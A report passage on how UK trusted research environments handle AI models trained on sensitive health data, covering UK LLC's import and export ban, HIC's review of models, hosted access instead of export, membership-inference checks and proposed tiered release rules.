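A report on the pilot by Clarke and colleagues found that the checks fitted into real projects without disrupting the analysis, but that users needed clearer guidance. It is less clear how many unsafe models such a review would miss. Preen and Smith, who also helped develop SACRO-ML, found that models that failed their quick structural checks nearly always proved vulnerable to attack, but many that passed were vulnerable too. A test can therefore give good reason to refuse a model, but can't certify that one is safe.

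### Environments that ban models and environments that review them

The UK Longitudinal Linkage Collaboration (UK LLC) links long-running population studies to health and other records. Under its policy of 21 May 2026, researchers may not bring pre-trained models, model weights or related training materials into its research environment, and may not take any AI model out. They may use AI methods inside it if these are scientifically appropriate, ethically approved and safe. To add AI models to an existing project, researchers must submit a new application. UK LLC calls the policy cautious, keeps it under review and expects to broaden what researchers may bring in.

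For agents, the ban on imports matters as much as the ban on exports, because researchers can't bring in the language model that an agent needs. They can instead have an agent write code outside, using invented data, and then apply to bring the code in.

HIC, which runs a secure research environment in Dundee, allows models into and out of the environment after review. HIC's *Disclosure control of AI/ML models* says staff check an incoming model's licence, scan it for malware and ask for evidence that it contains no data HIC is barred from hosting. For an outgoing model, they review the paperwork and run simulated attacks with full access to its parameters. HIC can still refuse, and warns that the process takes longer than an ordinary request.

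A third option is to let other people use the model without exporting it. Dementias Platform UK's *AI Risk Report* says researchers want to export models to publish them, train them on more data or use them in clinical care, but argues that none of these necessarily requires an export. For instance, other researchers can apply to use a published model inside the environment. *Enabling AI Research within a Trusted Research Environment* (Hotchkiss, Squires and Thompson, 2025) reports that the platform has built secure hosting for models and ways to test and train them on data held elsewhere. Membership inference is still possible with hosting, because LiRA needs only the model's predictions. But the operator can limit the number of queries, log them and withdraw access, none of which is possible after a model is released.

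Britain has no common rule yet for releasing trained models. *How to safely RELEASE-AI models* (Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting projects into tiers by how likely an attack is and how much harm a leak could do. HDR UK, the national institute for health data science, plans to develop shared guidelines during 2026–27 and test them in selected environments.

Tiered rules make more sense than a single rule for every model. UK LLC's ban is easy to defend for a large neural network, which nobody can fully inspect or recall once it is released, but harder to justify for a small model that a checker can read line by line. To predict readmissions, the hospital could choose a logistic regression and submit its 20 coefficients as a table, which an output checker can review like any other result. If the agent finds that a large collection of deep trees predicts slightly better,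 the hospital has to decide whether the improvement is worth a much longer review and a possible refusal.
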